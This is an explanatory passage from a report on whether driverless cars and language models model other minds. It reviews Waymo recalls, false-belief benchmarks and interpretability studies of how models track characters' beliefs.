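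The cars have had trouble with hand signals too. Waymo recalled them in November because they might not stay stopped after an officer directing traffic had told them to wait. A recall of a driverless car is usually a software update that the company installs itself, and Waymo completed its fix on 6 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision. A Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, and then something briefly hid the officer from view. The car had evidently interpreted the signal correctly at first. A human driver would assume that the hidden officer still wanted her to wait. A mind model could keep track of that wish, but the car could also just store the last instruction until it detected a new one.

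The school-bus failures are the best documented. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed for a bus but then drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to a software release of 20 August that had changed how the cars predict "the intended behavior of other agents". The cars are also supposed to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was holding up such a vehicle and drove on to clear the way.

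The car misjudged what the bus driver meant to do next, but it should have stayed where it was regardless. A car that obeyed the law without making any prediction about the bus would have done better. Waymo responded by changing its cars' priorities so that waiting for a school bus comes before getting out of another vehicle's way.

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the problem and reported no collisions. Austin's school district documented 19 violations. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district described a Waymo that drove past a stopped bus while a student was still in the road, then continued through an intersection where all the other vehicles had stopped. A driver who hadn't noticed the bus could still have inferred from the other vehicles that there was a reason to stop.

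Waymo finished installing the new software on 17 November 2025, but the school bus violations continued. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after the fix.

### Closed lanes and flooded roads

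Other failures have little to do with anticipating how people think. In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that its cars had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It updated the software and returned to the freeways on 25 June.

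The problem returned with eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo updated its software again. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three cars entered lanes marked off with cones days later. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The company stopped using freeways nationwide and filed a second recall, but was still working on a remedy in late November. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents that led to this recall.

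The cars mainly needed to recognise a closed lane and stay out of it. A better grasp of what people use cones for might also have helped, since a person who sees a row of cones may think of the workers behind them. Crash rates don't measure how well the cars avoid closed lanes, because a car can drive through a construction zone without hitting anyone, and Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways.

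Press reports disagree about how many vehicles the November recalls covered. Rivers gives 4,488 for each recall, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the number in Waymo's filing for the earlier construction-zone recall. The table sorts the recalls by what seems to have gone wrong. One of them concerned flooded roads, and Waymo described it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

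| Recall | Vehicles | Intent | Rules and priorities | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Wrongly predicted what other vehicles meant to do | Put clearing the way before waiting | No fault reported |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Not involved | Might slow down for deep water without stopping | Could detect the water |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Not involved | Put avoiding other hazards first | Sometimes missed the zone |
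| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Not involved | Failed to avoid closed lanes | Failed to recognise them properly |
| Hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not allow for an instruction that still applied | Moved off without permission | Lost sight of the officer |

Driverless cars can also mispredict things that have no intentions. Insurance Journal reports that an older recall concerned errors in predicting the movement of a towed vehicle, which goes where the tow truck takes it.

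The incidents behind a federal warning of July 2026 are harder to classify. Moon (2026), in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, reports that the regulator had found a "pattern" of such interference by driverless cars and demanded a solution from their makers. A car might get in a fire crew's way because it misreads a firefighter's gesture, fails to notice a hose, or stops in a bad place when its software can't find a safe route.

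### Are mind models unnecessary, or missing?

On city streets, driverless cars with no explicit model of people's minds have had injury crashes at a far lower rate than human drivers. This counts against the claim that a car can't drive safely among people without working out what they believe, want and intend. The cars don't necessarily predict people better than human drivers do, since constant attention and caution could account for much of the difference. Their networks may also have learned to track mental states internally.

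Waymo's cars also get help from staff, whom they can contact in unusual situations for more information about their surroundings. Waymo calls this remote assistance and says it helps the company expand safely. After the construction-zone incidents in the spring, Waymo made more of this help available to cars entering such zones.

Remote staff probably don't account for the low number of pedestrian injuries, because an emergency is usually over before anyone could answer a question about it. But they can explain a confusing scene to a car that has time to wait. If a car handles an officer's improvised detour well, that may be partly because a remote worker understood what the officer wanted.

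The failures could also mean that the cars can do without models of other minds only while the usual rules apply. Hogan argues that driving is as much about social interaction as rules. People wave each other through, look at faces to see who is paying attention, and work out their own order when traffic lights fail. During a blackout in San Francisco, Waymo had to take its cars off the road because they couldn't cope without working signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. This fits Baker and colleagues' experiments, where surface cues worked best in familiar situations.

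Engineers could write a rule for each of these situations or train the cars on more examples. Hogan expects Waymo to make progress in this way, one recall at a time. But a driver who can work out why the police are weaving across the road may respond correctly the first time she sees it, while a car without the right rule or training may get it wrong until someone updates its software. Because the cars share their software, a successful fix reaches all of them, but many can also make the same mistake at once, as seven did on 18 May.

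Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do so before it decided on the recall. Similar figures for hand signals and roadblocks would show whether the cars handle them worse than people do, or whether the cars' mistakes just attract more attention.

Driverless cars seem able to keep injury rates low on ordinary city streets without explicit models of other road users' minds, at least with remote staff to help. The evidence that they need such models when people improvise in traffic is weaker, because it rests on a few incidents that simpler changes might have prevented. NHTSA's inquiry into why cars kept passing school buses after the fix could add to that evidence. Better models of intent might help if the cars were still misjudging what other vehicles were about to do, but they would make no difference if the cars failed to see the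 stop arm.

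## Can language models work out what a person believes?

Researchers can ask a language model directly what a person believes, so they have tested models on the stories that psychologists use to test children, and then on much harder ones. The best models now pass the classic false-belief task almost every time, but they are less reliable when researchers change the plot. Some of their correct answers may come from recognising a familiar story.

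### Passing the children's test

In the best-known early study, Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, tested 11 language models on 40 false-belief tasks. Some followed the Sally-Anne pattern, and in the others somebody finds a container whose label doesn't match its contents. Such stories are easy to find online, so a research assistant who did not know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote new ones by hand, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

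Each task had eight scenarios. One was a false-belief story, three were similar stories in which the character knew the truth, and the other four repeated these with the objects or places swapped. A model passed a task only if it got all eight right, so a model with a 50 per cent chance on each scenario would pass about one task in 256. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, passed 75 per cent. A model equally likely to get any scenario right would need about 96 per cent accuracy to match that. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, compare GPT-4's result with that of six-year-old children. Kosinski left open whether theory of mind had emerged in language models without anyone planning it or the classic tests don't measure it.

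In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tried a wider range of tests on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B. They ran each test in 15 separate chats per model, gave it to about 50 people, and wrote new items where the originals were already public. All three models and the people had almost perfect scores on both old and new false-belief stories. GPT-4 also did better than people at recognising irony, taking hints, and explaining "strange stories", in which characters lie, joke or bluff.

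GPT-4 did worse than people only at spotting a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that there wasn't enough information to tell, though the expected answer was no. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right. It could evidently make the inference but hadn't given it as an answer to the original question. LLaMA2-70B outscored people on the original question, apparently because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever happened in the story. The original test had therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order.

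On the broader set of tasks in *ToMBench* (2024), versions of GPT-4 from 2023 scored about ten percentage points below people overall, but above people on false-belief stories. A model might do best on these stories because it tracks false beliefs easily, or because its training data contained so many of them.

### The transparent bag

False-belief stories are common in language models' training text. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (2026) points out that a model could pass a false-belief test by remembering a particular story or by learning how such stories usually go. Using new characters and objects rules out memory of a particular story, but the model could still rely on the usual pattern because the plot stays the same.

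In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman, a co-author of the paper by Hu and colleagues, changed the plot. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds an unfamiliar bag of popcorn with "chocolate" on the label. She can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. Ullman's version runs as follows:

1. There is popcorn in a bag, and no chocolate.
2. The bag is transparent plastic, so its contents are visible.
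3. The label nevertheless says "chocolate".
4. Sam, who has never come across this bag before, finds it.
5. She reads the label.
6. What does she believe is in the bag?

GPT-3.5, which had solved the original, still answered "chocolate". The new story keeps nearly everything from the old one, including the false label and the newcomer who reads it. A model that has learned only that newcomers in such stories believe the label will give the same answer to both. To answer "popcorn", it has to work out that Sam can see the popcorn through the clear plastic and so believes that popcorn is inside.

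Ullman also tried other changes, such as asking what the person who moved the object believes. According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), he turned two of Kosinski's 40 tasks into eight stories without a false belief. Eight stories are enough to show that the model's success was fragile, but too few to measure how often it would fail.

In a 2024 paper, Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested models on a much larger collection of standard and altered tasks. The models again did well on the standard tasks and failed on the altered ones, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models relied on shallow shortcuts. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

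One story used to test language models shows how hard it is to alter such tests fairly. A new engineer finds a hard drive of audio files labelled "video files". Her boss tells her to ignore the label because the drive contains audio, and then she reads it. She should believe her boss. However, the story introduces the label with the word "confusingly", and Hu and colleagues suspect that this leads readers to expect a confused character. Even without that word, readers tend to assume that a writer mentions a detail for a reason. A child watching two dolls act out a scene has less reason to assume this. Shapira and colleagues suggested that training models to be cooperative may make them pay too much attention to the false label.

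Ullman's critique assumed that people would find his changes trivial. Strachan and colleagues gave stories with such changes to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. The GPT models also did poorly, and Hu and colleagues note that language models did significantly worse than people. Some of the models' failures, but not all, therefore probably occurred because the stories were confusing.

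### Do reasoning models withstand the changes?

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested four reasoning models from 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and a version of Anthropic's Claude. Ullman's stories had been public long enough to end up in training data, so the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles.

The models made only one mistake on ordinary Sally-Anne stories, and they got most of the altered ones right too, including one about a see-through box of toys labelled as shoes. Claude, the only model whose reasoning de Haan and colleagues could turn off, earned 10 of 14 points on the altered stories with reasoning and 7 without. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box, writes "Nike shoes" on it, and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed there were shoes inside, but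 changed its answer when asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that training models to reason mainly helps them reach correct answers more reliably, and probably doesn't give them a new kind of ability.

On two of the stories, no model got full marks. In the first, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back into the room. The intended answer is that he will look on the suitcase, because he can see the flower there. Claude described the story in its reasoning as a classic false-belief task and chose the chest. The second story has a similar plot, in which a flower is moved from a clear bag of water into an aquarium. GPT-5 got half marks on it, and the other models got none.

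Claude seems to have made the mistake that Ullman warned about, letting a familiar plot override what the character could see. De Haan and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the stories require a reader to picture the room. The wording may also have misled Claude. Readers are told that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and are then asked where he will look. Many people might answer "on the chest", but de Haan and colleagues did not test people on the stories.

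On the strange stories, GPT-5 answered and explained everything correctly, while the other models occasionally misread sarcasm and double bluffs. In one story, a bag of flour bursts over a kitchen that a boy has been cleaning, and his father walks in and remarks how clean everything is. Claude and Grok-3-mini considered sarcasm but answered that the father hadn't noticed the flour. *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukacs and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with people on an adapted version of the strange stories test. GPT-4o, from 2024, did about as well as people even in the hardest conditions. The performance of earlier and smaller models depended heavily on how many clues a story contained, and irrelevant details sometimes misled them.

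A model's size still affects how well it does. *CogBattery* (2026) compared people with 54 models, most of them fairly small. People got 98.3 per cent of false-belief stories right, while the models averaged 77.2 per cent. Between 16 and 34 of the models answered all 14 main questions correctly, depending on how the stories were presented.

### What Amy thinks Ben thinks

People often have to form beliefs about other people's beliefs. A pedestrian may step out because she thinks the driver has seen her. To anticipate this, the driver has to judge whether she thinks he has seen her. Psychologists call "Where does Sally think the marble is?" a first-order question and "Where does Anne think Sally thinks it is?" a second-order one. "I think that you believe that she knows" adds another layer.

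In 2024 Winnie Street and colleagues reported that language models had reached adult human performance on higher-order questions, and that GPT-4 beat people at the sixth order. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many such questions are easier than they look. One example is "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched someone move the cake, and each knows that the others watched, the answer is simply where the cake is.

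They propose counting the events that a question depends on. Suppose Amy and Ben both see the cake go into the fridge. Ben leaves, and Amy moves it to the oven. The second event settles where Amy thinks the cake is, and the first settles where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is. If we add a layer and ask where Amy thinks Ben thinks *Amy* thinks it is, the first event settles that too. The question has three layers but depends on only two events. You and colleagues call this number the effective order:

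r = |{s₁, s₂, …, s_k}| ≤ k

Here k is the number of layers, s₁ is the latest event that settles the belief of the first person, s₂ is the latest event that settles the belief of the first two, and so on up to s_k for the whole chain. The vertical bars mean the number of different events among them.

Older tests do badly by this measure. In Hi-ToM, a test from 2023, only 3 of 120 fourth-order questions depended on four separate events. None of Street and colleagues' questions depended on more than three. For 10 of their 21 true statements with at least three layers, the story explicitly described what one character thought about another's mind. GPT-4's result was therefore weak evidence that it could keep track of six layers.

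You et al. then wrote 1,000 questions in which every layer depends on a different event, using stories full of deception, misunderstandings and news that arrives late. They tested four models in September 2026, mostly with reasoning turned off. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each order.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
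| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average with reasoning on | not given | not given | not given | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| 20 people | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

The models did better than people on fourth- and fifth-order questions, but the comparison is unfair. The participants answered questions on just three stories and could not reread them, while the models could refer to the full text. People's low scores may reflect poor memory for a complicated plot more than difficulty working out what others think.

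Reasoning and the form of the question both made a large difference. When Claude Opus 5.5 could choose from seven answers, its score on the written-out stories rose from 35.2 to 89.2 per cent, while GPT-6 Sol's score stayed almost the same. A tester could easily make either model look better at understanding beliefs by choosing the format.

Many of the wrong answers were correct answers to simpler questions. For example, a model asked what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks might report only what Amy thinks Ben thinks. You et al. examined two smaller models and found that such answers accounted for 75 per cent of Gemma 4 31B's fourth-order errors and half of Qwen3-32B's.

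The researchers also found a way to improve the models' accuracy. A language model first turns the story into a list of events, recording who saw each one and who knew that they had seen it. An ordinary computer program then looks up the answer. With reasoning turned on, this method raised average accuracy to 83.2 per cent at the fourth order and 85.8 per cent at the fifth. When the researchers supplied correct lists for a sample of 90 questions, the program answered all of them correctly, so the remaining mistakes on those questions came from the models' lists. The program is close to a mind model because it explicitly represents what each person believes, but it doesn't predict what anyone will do.

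### Beliefs that change

Most of these tests cover what someone believes at one moment, but people change their minds during a conversation. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tested whether models can track these changes. In one example, Alex wants to book a restaurant table and assumes same-day bookings are fine. The manager explains that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. The model then has to answer what Alex believes now, what Alex believed before, and when the belief changed.

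Six models, most of them from 2024, averaged 63.9 per cent on questions about a person's current beliefs but only 27.7 per cent on questions about earlier ones, where guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent. They scored 67.5 per cent on detecting when a belief had changed, so they had not simply missed the update. Llama 3.1 8B got only 12.1 per cent of the questions about earlier beliefs right, about half the score expected from guessing, so it must have favoured particular wrong answers, probably the newer belief.

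This matters for explaining what people have already done. If Alex had turned up that evening without a reservation, only the earlier belief would explain why. Nguyen and colleagues did not test reasoning models or give the questions to people. Another language model wrote the conversations, and language models also checked the questions. The models of late 2026 may not have this weakness, since they can reread a conversation step by step before they answer.

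### What a pass can show

A correct answer is weaker evidence if the model has seen the test before, a problem researchers call contamination. Hu and colleagues describe a version they call "training away". When someone publishes a story that a model gets wrong, the model's developer may add that story to the training data, and the model then gets it right. They compare this to a calculator that stores the answer to every multiplication it has got wrong. Its score keeps improving, but it still can't multiply. Outsiders can't tell whether this has happened to a model that its developer keeps updating, so Hu and colleagues recommend testing models that anyone can download and nobody will alter.

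*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a reply to Kosinski, suggests checking for a side effect of training. A model trained specifically on false-belief stories should start to attribute false beliefs to people who have none, for example when the container is transparent. The reasoning models of 2025 mostly passed this check with the shoebox but failed it with the flower on the suitcase. Pang and colleagues also call for tests whose whole pattern differs from that of the published ones.

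Good control questions can expose some shortcuts. A model that always answers that Sally will look where she left her marble will get every Sally-Anne story right, but fail when Sally watches the marble being moved. De Haan and colleagues quote results from a reworded version of ToMi, a collection of such stories. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 100 per cent on false beliefs, which on its own would suggest that it had mastered the task, but 36 per cent on true ones. GPT-4o scored 38.5 per cent on false beliefs and 80.5 per cent on true ones.

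The controls can contain mistakes too. When You and colleagues compared the original ToMi's official answers with those of their own program, the two agreed on only 68 per cent of the second-order questions that need no theory of mind. This fits earlier reports of inconsistent labels. Some of o1-preview's apparent failures may therefore be errors in the test.

Other controls deal with ordinary knowledge. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. Swapping the two rooms, as Kosinski did with his stories, would reveal this. A model that gets the transparent bag question wrong might not have worked out that Sam can see the popcorn, so researchers should ask about that separately. *CogBattery* found that models' accuracy fell less steeply than people's as questions gained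 more layers of belief. This doesn't show that the models reason better about minds, because the difference between belief questions and matched control questions had no consistent direction.

A model's mistake is harder to interpret when people make it too. Hu and colleagues distinguish whether a model gives the same answers as people from whether it arrives at them in the same way. A shared mistake is evidence that the answers match, but only weak evidence that the processes do, because the same mistake can have different causes. A person may fail a fourth-order question because she has forgotten part of the story, while a model that has the full text in its input may fail because it has picked out the wrong event. A confusing sentence could also mislead both.

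Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), editors of the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, observe that cognitive scientists treat human bias as evidence of how the mind works, while engineers treat it as a fault to correct. A system that has to anticipate people needs to expect their mistakes, though it doesn't need to share them. If Sam is putting away a clear bag of popcorn labelled as sweets, the system should know that the bag contains popcorn, that Sam can see this, and that Sam, if tired, might glance at the label and put the bag with the sweets.

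No single test can rule out every shortcut, and Pang and colleagues argue for combining several kinds of evidence, as researchers do when studying animals. One option is to have the model interact with another player instead of answering questions about stories. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 adapted to opponents of different sophistication in repeated games better than people did. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two copies of a model had to choose the same word without communicating. Most models confused their own information with their partner's.

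## How do language models arrive at the answer?

A language model that completes Sally's story with "basket" may have inferred what Sally believes. It may instead have used a general mechanism for tracking outdated information, or it may only have learned which words tend to follow similar stories. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by asking questions that a model relying on a shortcut should get wrong, and by examining what happens inside the network.

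### One theory, two settings

Someone who uses a theory of mind to predict a person's actions should also be able to use it to infer from an action what the person believed or wanted. The theory should work equally well in different settings, such as a kitchen and a cinema. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o for both abilities in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They were willing to accept a theory unlike the human one, as long as the model applied it consistently.

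In the first setting, Jason is in a room, next to a closed box and about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each contains apples, oranges or both, and Jason has beliefs about the contents, which may be wrong. He likes at least one of the fruits. The sensible choice is to open the box, unless he thinks it holds only fruit he dislikes and the basket holds fruit he likes. This exception applies in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so always guessing "box" would be right 85 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's predictions matched a set of rules that used Jason's beliefs, his desires and the distance more closely than they matched rules that left out one or more of these, so it wasn't simply guessing "box" every time.

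The second setting is a film festival where Jason can't speak the local language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours. Action and romance films replace apples and oranges, and waiting replaces walking. Because every situation in the room has a counterpart at the festival, a system that applied one theory to both should give matching answers. GPT-4o's predictions about what Jason would do correlated at only 0.48 between the two settings. The correlation was 0.78 when it inferred his beliefs from his actions, but 0.18 when it inferred his desires.

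GPT-4o was also inconsistent within each setting. If it infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he likes oranges, it should predict that walk when told he likes oranges. It often failed this check, and Muchovej and colleagues conclude that it had no single model of how mental states cause behaviour.

However, the settings are not quite equivalent. Jason can take an apple from a mixed box and leave the oranges, but he can't watch only the action in an action romance. If he dislikes romance, he might reasonably wait for a pure action film, so some of GPT-4o's mismatches may have been sensible answers. This difference doesn't explain why its answers conflicted within a single setting. The researchers compared GPT-4o with rules rather than with people answering the same questions, so we don't know how consistent a person would have been.

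Muchovej and colleagues used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which answered without reasoning first. They expected other models to have similar problems but tested none, and nobody seems to have published the same tests on a newer model. A reasoning model could work through Jason's preferences before answering, which might make its answers more consistent.

### How much do language statistics explain?

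Perhaps a model needs no theory at all, because ordinary patterns in text are enough to get the answer right. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, examined this possibility with 41 models that anyone can download, most of them from 2023 and 2024. In one of their stories, David stores some wine in the garage, gets a drink from the fridge and goes out for snacks. Marta moves the wine to the fridge while he is gone. The text breaks off after "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two possible endings:

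log odds = log P("garage") − log P("fridge")

Positive log odds mean that the model gives the garage a higher probability. In other versions David is there when Marta moves the wine, so the log odds should be negative. For 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on whether the character had been present. The models got an average of 56.4 per cent of the 192 passages right, and the best got 74.5 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and people got 82.7 per cent. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size.

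Trott and colleagues then checked whether the models' probabilities could account for people's answers. If people relied only on the patterns that a model had learned, its log odds should predict their answers, and knowing whether David saw the wine being moved shouldn't improve the prediction. For every model, it improved the prediction a great deal. The best model's log odds explained about a quarter of the variation in people's answers from one passage to another.

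Language statistics did seem sufficient to explain a smaller effect. People chose the original location more often after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the". Most of the models had the same bias, and the size of the human effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Speakers often use "thinks" when they doubt that something is true, and a learner could pick up this pattern from text alone.

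These results set a minimum for what text can teach, since a better model might explain more. They are also compatible with a model representing beliefs, since a network could learn from the statistics of text to keep track of what each character knows. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it has done so.

### Reading a belief from a network

As a language model processes a story, it turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Dozens of layers then update these lists in turn. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to later ones. One head might carry "basket" from the story to the end of the question. Anyone who can download a model can record these computations.

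To look for a particular piece of information, researchers train a probe, which is a simple formula that tries to read it from the activations:

P(statement is true) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers that researchers fit to examples with known answers. The function σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe works on new stories, the activations contain the information, but the network may not have used it. To test whether it did, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. They can shift the activations in a chosen direction (steering) or replace some of them with activations from another story (patching).

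Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, probed Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, with stories like this one. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or misses it. The researchers added a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and trained separate probes to predict whether it was true and whether Noor would believe it. The probes could predict whether the statement was true from many of the model's attention heads. They could not predict Noor's belief from most heads, but probes on a group in the middle layers were right more than 80 per cent of the time. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar results for models that handle images as well as text.

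When Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral's activations toward "Noor believes this, but it is false", its accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33 to 66 per cent. Steering in random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95 to 85 per cent, so steering made the model more likely to attribute false beliefs in general. But the share of stories for which Mistral answered both versions correctly also rose, from 31 to 58 per cent. In DeepSeek-7B, the other model they steered, that share barely changed, which suggests that steering mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another.

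*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, interprets these experiments as evidence that the models keep a character's perspective separate from the reader's. This seems right for Mistral, at least in simple stories, though the probes don't show how the model worked out what Noor believed.

### Looking back through the story

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process step by step, mainly in Llama-3-70B, a model from 2024. In their stories, two people in a restaurant each fill a container with a drink. Say that Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee. Asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model seems to proceed as follows:

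1. While reading, it marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and her container alongside the mark for the drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and her container, it looks back for the place where their marks are stored together and retrieves "second drink".
4. It looks back again to find out what the second drink was, and answers "coffee".

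The researchers call each of these retrievals a lookback. Their most convincing test used a second story, in which Carla comes first and pours tea. They copied the activations at the end of that story's question into the original run. When they copied them from a late layer, the model answered "tea". When they copied them from somewhat earlier layers, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This happened because the earlier activations contained "first drink" but not yet "tea", and the first drink in the original story was beer. A model that had merely associated Carla with a drink would probably not give this answer.

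Some stories also state whether one character can see what the other is doing. If Bob can't see Carla, the model should answer that he doesn't know what is in her container. Prakash and colleagues found that the model creates another mark at the sentence about who can see whom, and later uses it to retrieve information about the character being watched. When they copied activations from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he couldn't, the model named the drink. They are less sure what information the model retrieves, and couldn't determine this from stories with only two characters.

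Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models avoid confusing a belief with the facts, using short stories such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In three families of small models, they found that one part of the activations holds the colour and works in almost the same way whether the colour is believed or real. Another part, active at the question, selects which colour to report. When they copied this second part from an unrelated story about someone's belief, the answer switched from red to blue every time, and never to the other story's colour. Removing it from OLMo 2, a model from 2024, cut correct answers about beliefs from 96 per cent to zero. According to Steele and colleagues, a companion study found the same arrangement for fiction and imagined alternatives to reality, so it may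 not be specific to beliefs.

### False beliefs and false photographs

In 1990 the psychologist Deborah Zaitchik compared how preschoolers handle false beliefs and "false" photographs. If someone photographs a truck and the truck then moves, the photograph still shows it in the old place, just as a person who missed the move still believes it is there. A photograph has no mind, so the comparison can help show whether a subject treats beliefs differently from photographs.

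*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) makes this comparison inside Qwen2.5-14B, with some checks in Gemma-2-27B, both models from 2024. It also includes a version written in Python code, with no people or pictures.

| Version | Out of date | Up to date | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives off before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane | Alice sees Bob move the truck | Where would Alice go to find it? |
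| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before Bob moves it | Someone photographs it after the move | Where does the photograph show it? |
| Code | The program copies a list, then changes the original | The program gives the same list a second name, then changes it | What does the second list contain? |

To find out what each attention head does, they needed stories that differed in only one respect. Suppose that in one story the truck moves from Elm to Juniper and Alice misses it, while in another it moves from Juniper to Elm and she sees it. The correct answer to both is Elm. The researchers copied a single head's output from the first story into the second. If the head carries the answer, nothing should change, because the answer is the same. If it carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date, the model should shift toward Juniper, where the truck started in the second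 story. They measured the shift like this:

effect of a head = margin after copying − margin before copying

The margin is the model's raw score for the answer the researchers expected the copying to produce, minus its score for the original answer. Other pairs of stories differed in the answer but not in Alice's situation, or differed in both.

The heads fell into two largely separate groups. One group, mostly in layers 29 to 35, responds when a belief no longer matches the world. The other, in layers 36 to 46, retrieves the answer. When the researchers changed both things at once, they could predict each head's effect by adding its effects from the two separate experiments (correlation 0.98). They found a similar division in Gemma.

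Mostly the same heads detected divergence in all three versions. Across Qwen's 1,920 heads, the pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.87 with the pattern for code. Sahin and colleagues then steered 22 of the divergence heads with signals taken from each version. On the stories about Alice, the photograph signal shifted the model's preference by 23.2 points, slightly more than the belief signal (20.9), and the code signal shifted it by 15.6. The transfer was weaker in the other direction. The belief signal had 68 per cent of the photograph signal's effect on the photograph stories, and only 36 per cent of the code signal's effect on code. The model therefore uses some of the same mechanisms for all three versions, but probably not all of the same ones.

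The divergence signal appears to work partly by influencing which location the retrieval heads attend to. When the researchers removed it from stories in which Alice had missed the move, those heads attended more to the truck's current location than to the old one. The model still answered correctly on 94.2 per cent of these stories, down from 96.9, so it must have other ways to reach the answer.

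Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence signal and the lookback mechanism may be parts of one process, in which the signal determines whether a lookback fetches the old value or the new one. Their stories each involve only one belief, so they can't show how the model keeps several people's beliefs apart. If Alice missed the move and a friend saw it, the model would need information about whose belief was out of date, as well as a signal that something was. The marks that Prakash and colleagues describe could supply that information.

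The experiments used only three story templates, with a single change in each. Nobody has yet shown that the same heads are responsible when a character hears a false rumour or changes her mind twice. The researchers also can't rule out that their method missed some machinery the models use only for beliefs.

### Does general machinery count against theory of mind?

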